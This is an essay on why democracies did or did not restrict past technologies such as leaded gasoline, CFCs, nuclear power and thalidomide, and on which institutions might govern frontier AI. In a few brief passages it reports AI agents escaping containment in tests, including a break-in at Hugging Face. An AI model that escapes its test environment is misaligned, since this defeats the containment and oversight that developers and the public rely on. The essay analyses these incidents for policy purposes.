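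| Genetically modified crops (EU) | 1974 | 1990 (approval), 1998 (halt to approvals) | Seed companies, some farmers | Yes | No, but mad cow disease had damaged trust | Conventional crops |
| Human reproductive cloning | 1971 | 1990 (Germany) | A few researchers and clinics | Most people objected, but few campaigned | No | Other fertility treatments |

### Leaded gasoline

Around 1922, chemists at General Motors found that tetraethyl lead stopped engines from knocking, which made more powerful cars possible. In October 1922, a chemistry professor warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust would probably collect along busy streets. *A 'Gift of God'?*, by Rosner and Markowitz, reports that the official whose division would have investigated objected that the work might take a year, and recommended relying on the industry for data.

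GM then paid the federal Bureau of Mines to study the danger. At first the bureau was fairly free to report its conclusions. In June 1924 GM won the right to comment on the bureau's manuscripts before publication, and two months later the Ethyl Corporation, the new company that sold the additive, asked for and got the right to approve them. Bureau officials avoided the word "lead" in their own letters, in case a newspaper got hold of one.

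In late October 1924, five of the 49 workers at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey died of lead poisoning, and 35 others suffered severe symptoms such as tremors and hallucinations. New York City, Philadelphia and several states banned leaded gasoline. The day after the fifth death, the U.S. Bureau of Mines announced that it had found little danger to the public.

The disaster was visible and came almost at once, but it did not lead to a lasting rule. The victims had handled the concentrated additive, so the companies could treat their deaths as a problem of factory discipline. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, told a national conference in May 1925 that the public faced slower poisoning. He predicted that conditions would worsen so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded gasoline before the government noticed. He wanted companies to prove the additive harmless before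 they sold it, but most of the public health experts involved thought it unfair to ban a product without proof of harm.

Ethyl suspended sales while a committee of leading scientists examined 252 drivers, garage attendants and factory workers. After seven months, the committee found no good grounds for a ban, but it warned that wider use might cause chronic disease that such a short study could not detect. It urged Congress to pay for more research. Congress did not, and Ethyl paid instead. Production resumed in 1926, and the scientific consensus that followed lasted until 1965, according to *The removal of lead from gasoline* (Needleman, 2000). Robert Kehoe, who led the industry's research, wanted hard evidence of harm before any restriction. *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"* (Nriagu, 1998) connects this approach with decades of voluntary self-regulation.

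The committee's finding was defensible on the evidence it had. The bigger mistake was to let the seller pay for the follow-up, because a lack of evidence of harm is a poor sign of safety when nobody independent is looking for it. A restriction would have been fairly cheap, since Amoco sold lead-free gasoline from the 1920s to the 1970s, according to The Automobile and American Life (2016).

By the early 1970s, American cars were emitting 200,000 tons of lead a year. The new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) believed the Clean Air Act of 1970 allowed it to act without irrefutable proof of harm. Independent scientists were finding high levels of lead in roadside dust and in children's blood. Lead also ruined catalytic converters, which carmakers planned to use to meet other pollution limits, so GM, which had sold its share of Ethyl in 1962, needed unleaded fuel for its new cars.

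Bridbord and Hanson (2009), in *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation*, describe how they drafted the 1973 rule limiting lead in gasoline as young EPA employees. A lobbyist for an additive maker offered Hanson a better-paid job. Other federal departments opposed the rule, and the EPA issued it only after an environmental group won a court order giving the agency 30 days to decide. Lawsuits then delayed it until 1976. Industry witnesses had warned that as many as 50 refineries might close, but only one small, old refinery did, supposedly because of the rule.

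Between the late 1970s and about 2000, the share of young American children with elevated blood lead fell by 98%. Lead also came out of paint and food in those years, but Bridbord and Hanson attribute most of the fall to its removal from gasoline. According to The Nation (2000), about 68 million young children had toxic exposures to lead from gasoline between 1927 and 1987. Voters had demanded cleaner air in general, and it took officials, scientists and a court to turn that demand into a rule about lead.

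### The Montreal Protocol

DuPont, which had made tetraethyl lead, was also the world's largest producer of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, proposed that CFCs were destroying the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. DuPont argued that the science was too uncertain to justify rules. Consumers responded faster than Congress, and in 1975 the manufacturer Johnson Wax announced that it would stop using CFCs in its spray cans. Other companies followed, and in 1978 the EPA banned most CFC aerosols.

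Interest then faded. New estimates in the early 1980s put the likely loss of ozone at 2–4%, down from 10–15%, and DuPont stopped its research on substitutes. In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The next year DuPont supported an international limit on CFCs, which broke a united corporate front, according to Falkner's *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (2005). Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987 and agreed to halve production. Early in 1988 DuPont still told senators that severe cuts were unwarranted, but in March, within a week of a report that ozone was already thinning over the northern hemisphere, it announced that it would stop making CFCs. The treaty, which governments later tightened, has ended 99% of world production of ozone-depleting chemicals, according to *The global search and commercialization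 of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (2018).

Historians disagree about why DuPont changed its position. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, emphasize profit. CFCs had become a cheap commodity, while DuPont expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much and face fewer competitors. Customers would not pay that price while CFCs were on sale, so the market for substitutes depended on governments ending CFC sales.

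A rough calculation shows how switching from CFCs to substitutes could pay for DuPont. In the early 1980s, it sold about $600 million of CFCs a year and earned about 3% on them, or $18 million, according to Smith (1998). If it sold a third as much of the substitutes at five times the price and earned 10%, revenue would be $1 billion and profit $100 million. DuPont invested more than $500 million in alternatives, which the extra $82 million a year would repay in about six years. If DuPont alone had stopped making CFCs, its competitors would have kept selling the cheaper product and the plan would have failed.

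Ted Parson, a law professor who wrote a history of the Montreal Protocol, rejects the popular story that DuPont already had a substitute ready. He says in Grist's *No, ozone regulations were not easy* (2011) that the company stopped its research on substitutes when the threat of regulation receded around 1980 and resumed it when the threat returned. American producers had accepted at most a freeze, and they protested loudly against the treaty's 50% cut. The important technical advances came after governments had agreed to that cut.

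*lost in ozone again* (In It for the Gold, 2011) replies that Parson overstates his case. In 1980, DuPont patented a way of making the leading alternative to CFCs, and it applied for more than 20 related patents around the time of the treaty. In 1988, the head of its CFC division spoke of "an opportunity for a billion-pound market".

Both accounts can be largely right, because a company may know which chemical it wants without knowing how to make it cheaply or use it in a refrigerator. DuPont's research spending supports Parson's account of the timing. Smith found that until 1988 DuPont devoted a smaller share of sales to research on substitutes than it spent on research across the company. When DuPont announced the phase-out, it warned that buildings might need to be redesigned to let in breezes if alternatives for air conditioning were late, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont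 Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*. A company hiding a finished product would have had little reason to alarm its customers. Another common theory, that DuPont wanted a ban because its CFC patents were about to expire, is wrong because the patents had expired in the 1940s.

DuPont also had defensive reasons. Its own scientists concluded in 1986 that growing CFC production would seriously damage the ozone layer. Its environmental manager expected strict American rules unless the industry acted. Rules that applied only in the United States would have helped European competitors, as the aerosol ban had, whereas an international treaty would bind those competitors too.

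DuPont did not control the outcome. Electronics companies switched to washing circuit boards with water-based solutions instead of waiting for its new chemicals. Congress taxed the windfall from scarce CFCs and limited some of the substitutes. Maxwell and Briscoe recommend such alliances of "the green and the greedy", but they warn that the ozone case was unusually favorable. A few large producers stood to gain, and the costs were spread thinly because CFCs were a small part of the price of a refrigerator.

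### Nuclear power

Opposition to nuclear power began before its best-known accidents. In November 1978 Austrians voted, by 50.5% to 49.5%, not to open a finished reactor. Four months later a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and in 1986 an explosion at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, spread fallout across Europe. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, and Italy had closed its last reactors by 1990. Both countries rejected nuclear power even though reactor builders and utilities had billions of dollars at stake.

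This history contradicts the pessimistic argument's premises about voters and organized interests. It also shows that voters can demand a restriction that increases deaths, because electricity companies that did not build reactors mostly burned more coal and gas, which cause deadly air pollution. Kharecha and Hansen's *Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Historical and Projected Nuclear Power* estimated that nuclear power had prevented about 1.84 million deaths from air pollution. When Germany shut down reactors after the Fukushima accident of 2011, extra pollution, mostly from coal, caused about 1,100 more premature deaths a year, according to a study summarized in ACSH's *Nuclear Power*. ACSH is an advocacy group, but it is well established that pollution from burning coal kills people.

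Economists made a more dramatic estimate by comparing construction after Chernobyl with the earlier trend. They calculated that the accident led to 389 fewer nuclear plants over 38 years, almost all of them in democracies, and to the loss of 318 million years of life in those countries. Marginal Revolution's *The Unseen Fallout* (2024) quotes these figures and accepts the conclusion, though it considers the pollution index behind them somewhat high. Reason's *Nuclear Energy Prevents Air Pollution and Saves Lives* calls the conclusion preliminary.

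The figure does look too high. If each of the 1.84 million deaths that Kharecha and Hansen count as prevented would have taken ten years of life, the world's reactors had saved about 18 million life-years. The economists estimate that a roughly similar number of unbuilt plants would have saved 17 times as many. They also assume that construction would have continued at its earlier pace, but American utilities had been canceling orders since the mid-1970s, as costs rose and demand for electricity grew more slowly than they had expected. Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* agrees that public worry contributed to the decline but says there were other reasons.

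Even the lower figure leaves a large net loss of life. A United Nations-backed group estimated in 2005 that radiation from Chernobyl might eventually kill up to 4,000 people. If each lost 20 years, that is 80,000 life-years. The missing reactors would have had to cause about 230 such accidents to cancel out the 18 million life-years they would have saved. If the true death toll were ten times higher and Chernobyl explained only a tenth of the missing reactors, it would still take more than two such accidents. Authorities also moved about 350,000 people from their homes, a harm this comparison leaves out. But on this evidence the slowdown probably did more harm than good.

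It was harder to know that in 1986. Scientists had weaker evidence about air pollution and could not identify the particular people coal smoke had killed, while voters could see Chernobyl on television. Voters were asking their governments to prevent a disaster, which, according to the pessimistic argument, they rarely do, but they were comparing nuclear power with coal without being able to see the harm coal did.

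### Tobacco, thalidomide, crops and cloning

Studies published in 1950 linked smoking to lung cancer. American cigarette makers responded by funding their own research and stressing the remaining doubts, much as Ethyl had. In 1965, a year after an official report confirmed the link, Congress required only a warning on the packet and barred states from requiring stricter ones. Smoking killed far more people than Chernobyl did, but the deaths came one at a time, decades after people started smoking, and millions of voters did not want to quit.

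Thalidomide, a sedative that doctors also prescribed for morning sickness, produced the quickest response. A British doctor reported nerve damage at the end of 1960, and by late 1961 physicians had connected the drug to severe birth defects. It harmed about 10,000 children worldwide. Few were American, because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, had refused to approve it. Senator Estes Kefauver already had a drug bill, originally aimed largely at high prices, but opponents had weakened it in committee. After newspapers told Kelsey's story in July 1962, Congress strengthened the bill and passed it within three months.

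The thalidomide disaster helped pass a 1962 law that would not have prevented it. Kelsey had stopped thalidomide under a 1938 law that required evidence of safety, and the 1962 law added a requirement to prove that a drug worked. Sam Peltzman later estimated that the number of new drugs fell by more than half, with little improvement in their quality, though other researchers dispute how much of the fall the law caused.

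European governments restricted genetically modified crops even though the crops had caused no disaster. Scientists had called for caution about gene splicing in 1974, and from 1990 companies needed approval to release modified organisms. When modified food reached shops in the late 1990s, Europeans had just learned that beef from cattle with mad cow disease could kill people, after years of official reassurance. Supermarkets removed modified ingredients, and the EU approved no new crops from 1998 to 2004. The restrictions mainly hurt seed companies, many of them American, while shoppers still had plenty of ordinary food. Most scientific reviews have found approved modified crops as safe as conventional ones, so this may be another case of excessive restriction.

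Restrictions on human reproductive cloning faced even less resistance. James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, warned about it in 1971. Germany banned it in 1990, and many countries followed after British scientists announced the birth of Dolly the cloned sheep in 1997. Hardly anyone was making money from it. Even so, the US Congress never passed a ban, because senators could not agree on whether to also forbid cloning embryos for research, in which some researchers and patients had a stake.

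### What made restrictions easier

Harm leads to a rule more easily when people can see it and trace it to a product. Doctors could connect a birth defect to a pill taken a few months earlier, but no parent could tell that leaded gasoline had lowered a child's test scores. In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland uses the term "focusing events" for sudden, rare and harmful events that the public and officials learn about at the same time. He found that these events change policy more where an organized group is ready to use them, much as Kefauver was in 1962. *Policy Shock* (2017), a collection of studies of oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crises, found no standard response. Some crises led to stricter rules, while others led to new agencies or very little change.

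The 1924 deaths from leaded gasoline show why a disaster may not be enough to bring restrictions. The victims were obvious and a substitute was on sale, but the powerful companies were united behind lead. By 1973 the carmakers needed unleaded fuel, and the additive makers and refiners were almost alone in fighting restrictions. DuPont similarly broke with other CFC producers. The split over lead came at about the same time as a new agency, a new law and better science, so its separate effect is hard to measure.

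Voters and companies lose less from a restriction when a substitute exists, but this can also make a bad restriction easier to pass. Europeans could turn against nuclear power without losing electricity because they had coal. The Montreal Protocol is evidence that a credible rule can speed up the search for a substitute, although chemists already had promising candidates when that search began.

Restrictions were also easier to impose before an industry had grown up around the technology, as with cloning and as the Collingridge dilemma would suggest. Tobacco had a huge established industry, no sudden disaster, no close substitute and little division among its producers, and the first national rule on it required only a warning label.

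### Technologies that nobody built

A list of famous regulations leaves out technologies abandoned before they became products. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas has collected about 160 candidates, many of which need more research. His *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) describes nuclear-powered aircraft, radiological weapons, and a plan for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. States abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programs they considered or began.

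Maas argues that we underestimate restraint because we remember failed treaties better than weapons that were never built. People also tend to assume that an abandoned technology could never have worked. In some of his cases, the deciding factor was cost or bureaucratic infighting, but in a few, governments seem to have stopped because of risk, treaties or public pressure.

Many of the examples are weak evidence that societies can restrain a technology on purpose. Maas attributes the early decline of electric cars partly to the belief that gasoline cars were more masculine, but poor batteries are a simpler explanation. English investors avoided mechanized sawmills for centuries because they wrongly thought Parliament had banned them, so that delay was unintended. A government could learn from this that legal uncertainty discourages investment, but such uncertainty would discourage useful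 inventions too.

Maas suggests that unilateral restraint was more likely when a technology took a long time to develop and earned nothing in the meantime, when one institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. He thinks these conditions are absent or weaker for AI. He concludes only that governments should know whether they could stop AI, not that they should stop it.

### The limits of seven cases

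With only seven cases and four favorable conditions, a pattern could easily appear by chance. The sample also overrepresents technologies that governments eventually restricted, so it cannot show how often they failed to restrict a dangerous one. Hindsight also affects the judgments. Henderson looks wise because he was right about lead, but in the 1920s other experts were probably issuing equally confident warnings about products that turned out to be harmless.

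A more serious problem is that society survived the first disaster in every case that had one. Thalidomide injured thousands of children, and Congress could then change the law to protect others. If society can survive the first major AI accident in the same way, these cases give some reason to expect a response. They give no guidance about a catastrophe that leaves nobody able to respond. The ozone treaty is the closest example of governments acting before irreversible global harm, but scientists had already measured a hole in the ozone layer by then.

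### Which conditions AI meets

AI partly meets the condition of visible, attributable harm. LawAI (2026) reports that by late August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute had all announced serious failures to contain AI agents. Each organization identified its own systems as the source, whereas no one could identify the source of the lead in a child's blood. Slower harms from AI would be harder to trace. For example, a graduate who cannot find a first job does not know whether the cause is AI, a weak economy or her own application.

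After the deaths of 1924, factories learned to protect workers from tetraethyl lead, but the danger to the public from leaded gasoline remained. Officials might likewise respond to the break-in at Hugging Face by requiring developers to contain their agents during tests, without addressing a different danger from the finished product, such as help with making a biological weapon.

Anthropic and OpenAI have asked for binding rules, while Meta has resisted a slowdown. But frontier models are most of what OpenAI and Anthropic sell, whereas CFCs brought in only about 2% of DuPont's sales, and DuPont expected to replace them with something more profitable. A testing rule could create a market for models that pass, much as the CFC treaty did for new refrigerants. OpenAI and Anthropic might therefore gain from a testing rule, but a long pause would give them nothing new to sell.

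Whether AI has a substitute depends on the rule restricting it. Nothing else does everything a frontier model does, but if a government delayed the next model, people could keep using the current one. Patients waiting for a drug that only a better model could find, however, would have no substitute.

One troubling similarity between AI and leaded gasoline is that companies have had some control over the evidence about their own products. METR could tell readers that Anthropic had redacted parts of its report, whereas the Bureau of Mines accepted Ethyl's veto without telling the public. Independent funding and a right to publish would have made the lead studies more trustworthy, and would do the same for AI audits.

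AI does not meet the condition of having few commercial interests at the start. Governments considering a limit on frontier models face rich companies, millions of users and an economy that increasingly depends on data centers. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that changes in AI development may make restraint harder for governments that later decide they want it. The example of cloning is still relevant to some uses of AI that do not yet have paying customers, such as letting a model direct the training of its successor without human approval. These may be easier to restrict now than after companies rely on them.

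## Whether other institutions would do better

American children breathed lead from gasoline for half a century before an elected government restricted it, and there may be less time to govern AI. If democracies act too late, another kind of institution might do better. The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued in their 2012 book *Unfit for the Future* that liberal democracies struggle to adopt restraints their voters dislike. Hans Jonas had raised similar doubts in *The Imperative of Responsibility*, first published in German in 1979. All three were more concerned with the environment and weapons than with AI, but their reasoning applies to any technology whose dangers appear late or affect strangers.

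### Voters as the weak point

For most of human history, people lived in groups of no more than about 150, as Savulescu and Persson explain in *Unfit for the future* (2012), an article drawn from their book. Life in small groups shaped our moral feelings, so we care most about family and friends, the near future, and harm we cause by ourselves. These feelings work badly when billions of people each add an undetectable amount of carbon dioxide to the air. Few will cut back voluntarily, so the law would have to make them. But a politician who proposed a tough enough law would probably lose the next election. Hauskeller (2012), who finds little fault with the argument despite his doubts about human enhancement, summarizes it as the claim that democracy can only allow popular policies.

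Savulescu and Persson also argue that the jury theorem, a standard defense of democracy, can count against it. According to the theorem, if each voter is slightly more likely to be right than wrong, the majority of a large electorate is almost certain to be right. In a town of 10,001 voters who each have a 51% chance of choosing the better of two policies, the majority chooses it about 98% of the time. If bias lowers each voter's chance to 49%, the majority chooses it only about 2% of the time.

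The theorem assumes that voters make their mistakes independently. Voters who follow the same news tend to make the same mistakes, so the theorem overstates how reliably a majority is right or wrong. Voters also may not usually be wrong about prevention, since most people in the survey by Gilens and colleagues preferred it to relief.

Two other philosophers, Russell Powell and Allen Buchanan, replied that good institutions can make people behave well without changing how they feel. A fine can stop a factory owner from polluting a river even if he cares nothing for the people downstream. Persson and Savulescu (2017), in *Moral Hard‐Wiring and Moral Enhancement*, accept this, but say voters must first elect politicians who propose such institutions. They point out that few rich democracies have met the United Nations' old target of giving 0.7% of national output to poorer countries.

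Foreign aid is a hard test for democracies because most of the benefit goes to people who cannot vote in the donor country. A rule that prevented an AI catastrophe would also protect the voters who gave something up for it, perhaps quite soon, so indifference to strangers and to the distant future would explain less of their reluctance to support it.

Persson and Savulescu want to strengthen voters' moral motivation through education and, if researchers can find safe methods, through drugs or genetic changes. They present biomedical enhancement as one tool among several and admit that effective methods may never be found. Their book considers dictatorship before reaching this proposal, according to Crompton (2014, *Book Review*).

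Andersson (2014), in *Moral Enhancement Won't Work*, objects that the people running a moral enhancement program would have the same moral defects as everyone else. One of his readers replied that this objection would also rule out moral education, since flawed adults teach it. Sparrow (2014), in *Egalitarianism and Moral Bioenhancement*, adds that selfish people would leave a voluntary treatment to others, so the program would run into the problem it was meant to solve. A state would have to make the treatment compulsory, perhaps by putting a drug in the drinking water, and a legislature that cannot pass an audit requirement for AI companies is unlikely to approve that.

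Jonas thought that older ethics dealt mainly with neighbors and immediate effects, but that modern technology let people do irreversible damage to the conditions of human life. He concluded that we have a duty to make sure there will be future people who can live genuinely human lives, and that when so much is at stake and forecasts conflict, we should give more weight to the gloomier one. Because elected governments answer to present interests and people who do not yet exist cannot lobby, Jonas considered whether a well-meaning and well-informed tyranny might impose sacrifices more easily. He doubted that the communist states of his day would, since they shared the West's faith in technology.

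His rule about forecasts gives little guidance when both choices have gloomy forecasts. Voters who rejected nuclear power after Chernobyl followed the gloomy forecast that was visible to them, and more people probably died from coal smoke as a result. His argument for tyranny also depends on the ruler staying well-meaning and well-informed, and a tyranny has no reliable way to replace a ruler who is neither.

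### Do autocracies restrain technology better?

Persuasion's *The Myth of Authoritarian Efficiency* sets out, then rejects, the case for autocracy in climate policy. Such policy imposes costs now for the benefit of people who cannot vote, has to override well-organized interests, and must stay consistent for longer than any electoral cycle. In principle, a ruler who never faces an election could do all three.

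China has regulated AI earlier and more broadly than the United States. Since 2022 its companies have had to let users switch off personalized recommendations, and delivery platforms have had to consider workers' rights when their algorithms assign orders and set pay. Rules on generative AI followed in August 2023, requiring public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values" and not produce content that incites people to subvert the state. Services that could sway public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with the government.

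Some of these rules protect consumers and workers, but the strictest ones protect the Communist Party. The 2023 rules exempt models that a company does not offer to the public, so they would not cover a model that broke out of a test, as OpenAI's agents did, though other Chinese laws might.

China relaxed its 2023 chatbot rules before finalizing them. The April draft required chatbots' output to be true and accurate, which no developer could guarantee. The final version asked companies to take effective measures to improve accuracy. This was probably a sensible change, but it shows that a government worried about growth and foreign rivals can soften its rules even if it doesn't face voters.

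The Soviet nuclear record is worse. In 1957, a tank of radioactive waste exploded at the Mayak plutonium plant in the Urals. The authorities moved about 10,000 people from their homes and did not publicly admit the accident until 1989. In 1983, tests at a reactor in Lithuania showed that lowering the control rods, which should shut a reactor down, could briefly increase its power. The designers knew of the flaw but did not make the danger clear to the operators of similar reactors, including those at Chernobyl. When the operators there pressed the shutdown button in 1986, the flaw contributed to the explosion.

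Democracies hid nuclear dangers too. The British government held back a critical report on a 1957 reactor fire at Windscale. But British newspapers could report the fire and the ban on local milk, while most Soviet citizens had no way to learn about Mayak. However, by the economists' estimate in the last section, almost all the reactors that went unbuilt after Chernobyl would have been in democracies, so autocracies largely avoided that excess of caution.

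China builds renewable power very quickly, but it has emitted more carbon dioxide than any other country since 2006. By 2019 its emissions exceeded those of all developed countries combined, according to *Can Autocracy Handle Climate Change*. China also has roughly as many people as those countries, so the total alone is not evidence of bad policy. *The Perils of Climate Alarmism* (2025) attributes China's success with renewables to particular institutions, not to authoritarianism itself. Egypt's government is also unaccountable, yet Persuasion reports that the country's emissions may rise by 15 to 40 percent by 2030.

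Comparing many countries is more informative than picking a few examples. Michèle Bättig and Thomas Bernauer examined 185 countries from 1990 to 2004 and found that democracies made stronger commitments on climate change. It was much less clear whether those commitments lowered emissions. Democracies also tend to be richer, so it is hard to separate the effect of elections from that of wealth.

An autocracy can still depend on the industries it would need to restrain. The Diplomat's *Authoritarianism Can't Beat Climate Change* (2021) explains that without elections, the Chinese government relies on economic performance for its legitimacy, and that heavily polluting industries supply much of that performance. It also reports that a Chinese schoolgirl, Ou Hongyi, was told she could not return to school unless she gave up her climate protests. A country that silences people like her will also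 hear less from engineers who think a model is unsafe. Such warnings matter more for AI than for climate change, because satellites can measure carbon dioxide but outsiders often cannot see what is happening inside an AI developer.

### Regulators insulated from elections

Democracies have other ways to limit the influence of elections. Elected politicians would have to adopt any of these first, so Persson and Savulescu's reply to Powell and Buchanan still applies. But voters may accept an institution even if they dislike some of its decisions. For example, people who complain about high interest rates rarely campaign to abolish the central bank.

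An independent regulator would not need voters to reward prevention. Central banks are the usual model. A government that cuts interest rates before an election gets a boom first and inflation later. Once companies and workers expect this, they raise prices and wages in advance, and the country gets the inflation without the boom. A central banker who does not face election can resist the temptation to cut rates, which makes her promise of stable prices more believable.

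In 1993 Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers compared 16 rich countries and found that those with more independent central banks had lower inflation and no worse growth. Independence may not have caused the lower inflation, because a public that hates inflation, as Germany's did, may both create an independent bank and support it when it raises rates.

An AI regulator would have a harder job than a central bank, and its performance would be harder to judge. Inflation figures come out every month, but a decade without an AI catastrophe would be weak evidence of the regulator's skill. Legislators could judge it on more frequent events, such as how often AI agents escape from test environments, but the regulator might then neglect rarer dangers.

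The regulator might also be too strict, because officials are blamed for accidents they allow, while few people notice when their caution delays a medicine. Dickinson warns of a different failure, which he calls ossification. Rulemaking in the United States now requires so many procedures that agencies avoid updating their rules, which is a particular problem when the technology changes every few months. If Congress exempted an AI regulator from some of those procedures, the regulator could move faster, but the public would have fewer chances to object.

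Agencies can also lose their independence. In March 2025 Trump dismissed both Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission, although a 1935 Supreme Court ruling had protected commissioners from removal without cause. An agency protected from presidents may still be captured by the industry it regulates.

### Liability and compulsory insurance

Liability law can give competitors a reason to restrain themselves when they otherwise would not. If all developers have to pay for the damage their models do to strangers, caution can be profitable even when they are racing each other. Officials also do not have to decide in advance which precautions are worth taking.

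Liability gives a company reason to prevent harm only up to the amount the company can pay. Suppose a $1 billion precaution would cut the chance of a $2 trillion catastrophe by one in 1,000. The precaution is worth $2 billion to society. But a developer worth $100 billion can lose no more than that, so the precaution is worth only $100 million to it, and it will not buy it.

Compulsory insurance makes more money available and gives an insurer a reason to inspect the company. American nuclear operators must insure each site and must also contribute if an accident at any reactor costs more than that site's insurance covers. This gives every operator an interest in the others' safety. But the pool is only about $16 billion, and the law caps the industry's liability at roughly that amount, which is less than 1% of a $2 trillion loss.

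Some of the best evidence that insurance can prevent accidents comes from underground fuel tanks. Michigan stopped using a public fund to pay for cleaning up leaks, and tank owners had to buy private insurance. Insurers charged more for tanks that were likely to leak, so owners replaced them. Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White estimated in 2011 that the change reduced leaks by more than 20%.

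Insurers had thousands of leaks to learn from, and they might soon have enough incidents to price the damage that AI agents do to other companies' computers. They could only guess at a premium for an AI-assisted pandemic, so they might exclude it from the policy. A victim would also have to prove which model had helped the attacker.

Liability rules can leave companies too cautious as well as too careless. A developer that pays for all the harm its model does but collects only part of the benefit may withhold a model that would do more good than harm. Compulsory insurance could also drive out small developers and people who give their models away, who may have no revenue to pay the premiums.

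### Licensed private verifiers

Organized interests can weaken rules when a government depends on the industry for expertise, and private verifiers could reduce that dependence. Under Ball's proposal, a government would license several private bodies to certify developers. Participation would be voluntary, and developers that met a body's standards would be protected from lawsuits over what customers did with their models. The bodies would compete on cost and methods, and the government could withdraw a license from one that was too lenient.

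Ball proposes certifying companies rather than individual models, because developers now change their models almost every week. A verifier could also pass safety information between rivals that might fear antitrust trouble if they shared it directly. The first version of SB 813, a bill that California state senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, was similar. The state attorney general would have licensed the verifiers, and certified developers would have had some protection in lawsuits over injuries and property damage.

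An experiment in India shows how such a system could fail and how to repair it. In the state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors routinely reported illegal emissions as legal. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) randomly assigned some of 473 factories to a system that picked their auditors at random, paid the auditors from a common fund, and had other inspectors recheck some of the readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories polluted less.

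Ball's verifiers would compete for customers, so they would have the same motive to be lenient as the original auditors in Gujarat. He includes safeguards against a race to the bottom, but the experiment suggests that assigning verifiers at random would be safer, though it would give up some of the competition he values. A certificate from a lenient verifier could also do more harm than no certificate, because it would remove the threat of a lawsuit without replacing it with real scrutiny.

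The Knight Institute's *The Democratic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* raises a further doubt about private bodies that take over public tasks, citing the "Supreme Court" Facebook created to make decisions about content. Voters cannot remove the members of such a body, though Ball's verifiers would at least answer to an elected government.

### Citizens' assemblies

A citizens' assembly brings together ordinary people, chosen by lot, to study an issue and recommend policies. Its members have time to learn about a danger that most voters ignore, and they do not need to raise campaign money or win re-election. An assembly could therefore show legislators what the public might want if it knew more.

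In October 2019, 150 French citizens began nine months of work on how to cut greenhouse gas emissions fairly. They made 149 proposals, which President Emmanuel Macron had promised to pass on "without filter". In 2021 the French news site Reporterre found that the government had adopted only 10% of them unchanged, or about 15. The government claimed a much higher share because it also counted proposals it had adopted in part. The citizens gave the government an average of 3.3 out of 10 for how it had used their work.

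The ban on domestic flights shows what partial adoption could mean. The assembly wanted to end flights wherever a train could make the trip in less than four hours, but parliament set the limit in law at two and a half hours, which spared most routes. The narrower ban may have been reasonable, but it was the airlines' preference rather than the assembly's.

The French case suggests that an assembly can solve the problem of inattentive voters but does little about organized interests, because its proposals still have to pass through ministries and parliament. Lobbyists cannot predict who will be chosen for an assembly, but they can wait until it finishes or try to influence which experts it hears. A government can also narrow the question the assembly is asked. An assembly on AI would depend heavily on its experts, since few members would know how to judge a developer's safety tests.

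Making an assembly's decisions binding would give it more power over lobbyists, but 150 unelected people would then make law for everyone else.

### Treaties

A treaty could help with the AI race between countries, which no national law can control. Two countries that would each slow down only if the other did could both do so under a binding agreement, provided that each can detect cheating.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is the most relevant success. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today. Most other countries have promised not to build them, and they let international inspectors check their nuclear material. Many of those countries never wanted a bomb, so their restraint is not all due to the treaty. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to allow for this in a 2016 study and still found that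 joining the treaty made a country less likely to pursue nuclear weapons.

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union joined and then secretly expanded its biological weapons program until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat.

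AI falls between these cases. Training a frontier model takes a large building full of chips, which is easier to find than a biological laboratory. But an inspector who finds the building cannot easily tell what the chips are doing, and better methods keep reducing the number of chips a given model needs. A treaty limiting frontier training would need inspectors inside data centers, and governments would worry that the inspectors might steal secrets.

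Treaties can also favor the countries that write them. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty allowed five powers to keep their weapons, and an AI treaty might let the United States and China keep their lead while stopping India or France from catching up. Treaties still depend on domestic politics. The US Senate has to approve a treaty by a two-thirds vote, which would take as many Republican votes as overriding a veto in the Senate.

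### The right to impose an unwanted restriction

The best argument for letting one of these institutions impose a restriction that most voters reject is that a majority has no right to endanger people who have not agreed to the risk. If a town votes to let its factory poison a river, the vote does not bind the people downstream. Americans are about 4% of the world's population, so nearly everyone whom an American AI disaster might harm has no vote on American AI policy. It might also harm future generations, who cannot vote in any country.

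People without a vote also stand to lose from a restriction, including foreign patients whom a better model might cure and future people who would have been richer without it. The argument from harm shows that a majority's preference does not settle the question, but it does not show how the question should be settled or who should settle it. Persuasion's *Dictators Won't Solve Climate Change* considers a regime that claims to represent future generations. Such a regime could claim almost anything on their behalf, because they cannot contradict it.

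The argument from political equality starts from people's disagreement about what is necessary. Giving everyone an equal vote respects each person's judgment equally, whereas a ruling group that overrides the majority treats its own judgment as worth more. Sparrow raises this objection to moral enhancement, arguing that if a treatment made some people reliably more moral, they would seem entitled to more political power. Even a treatment that did not work could give authoritarians an excuse to claim more power.

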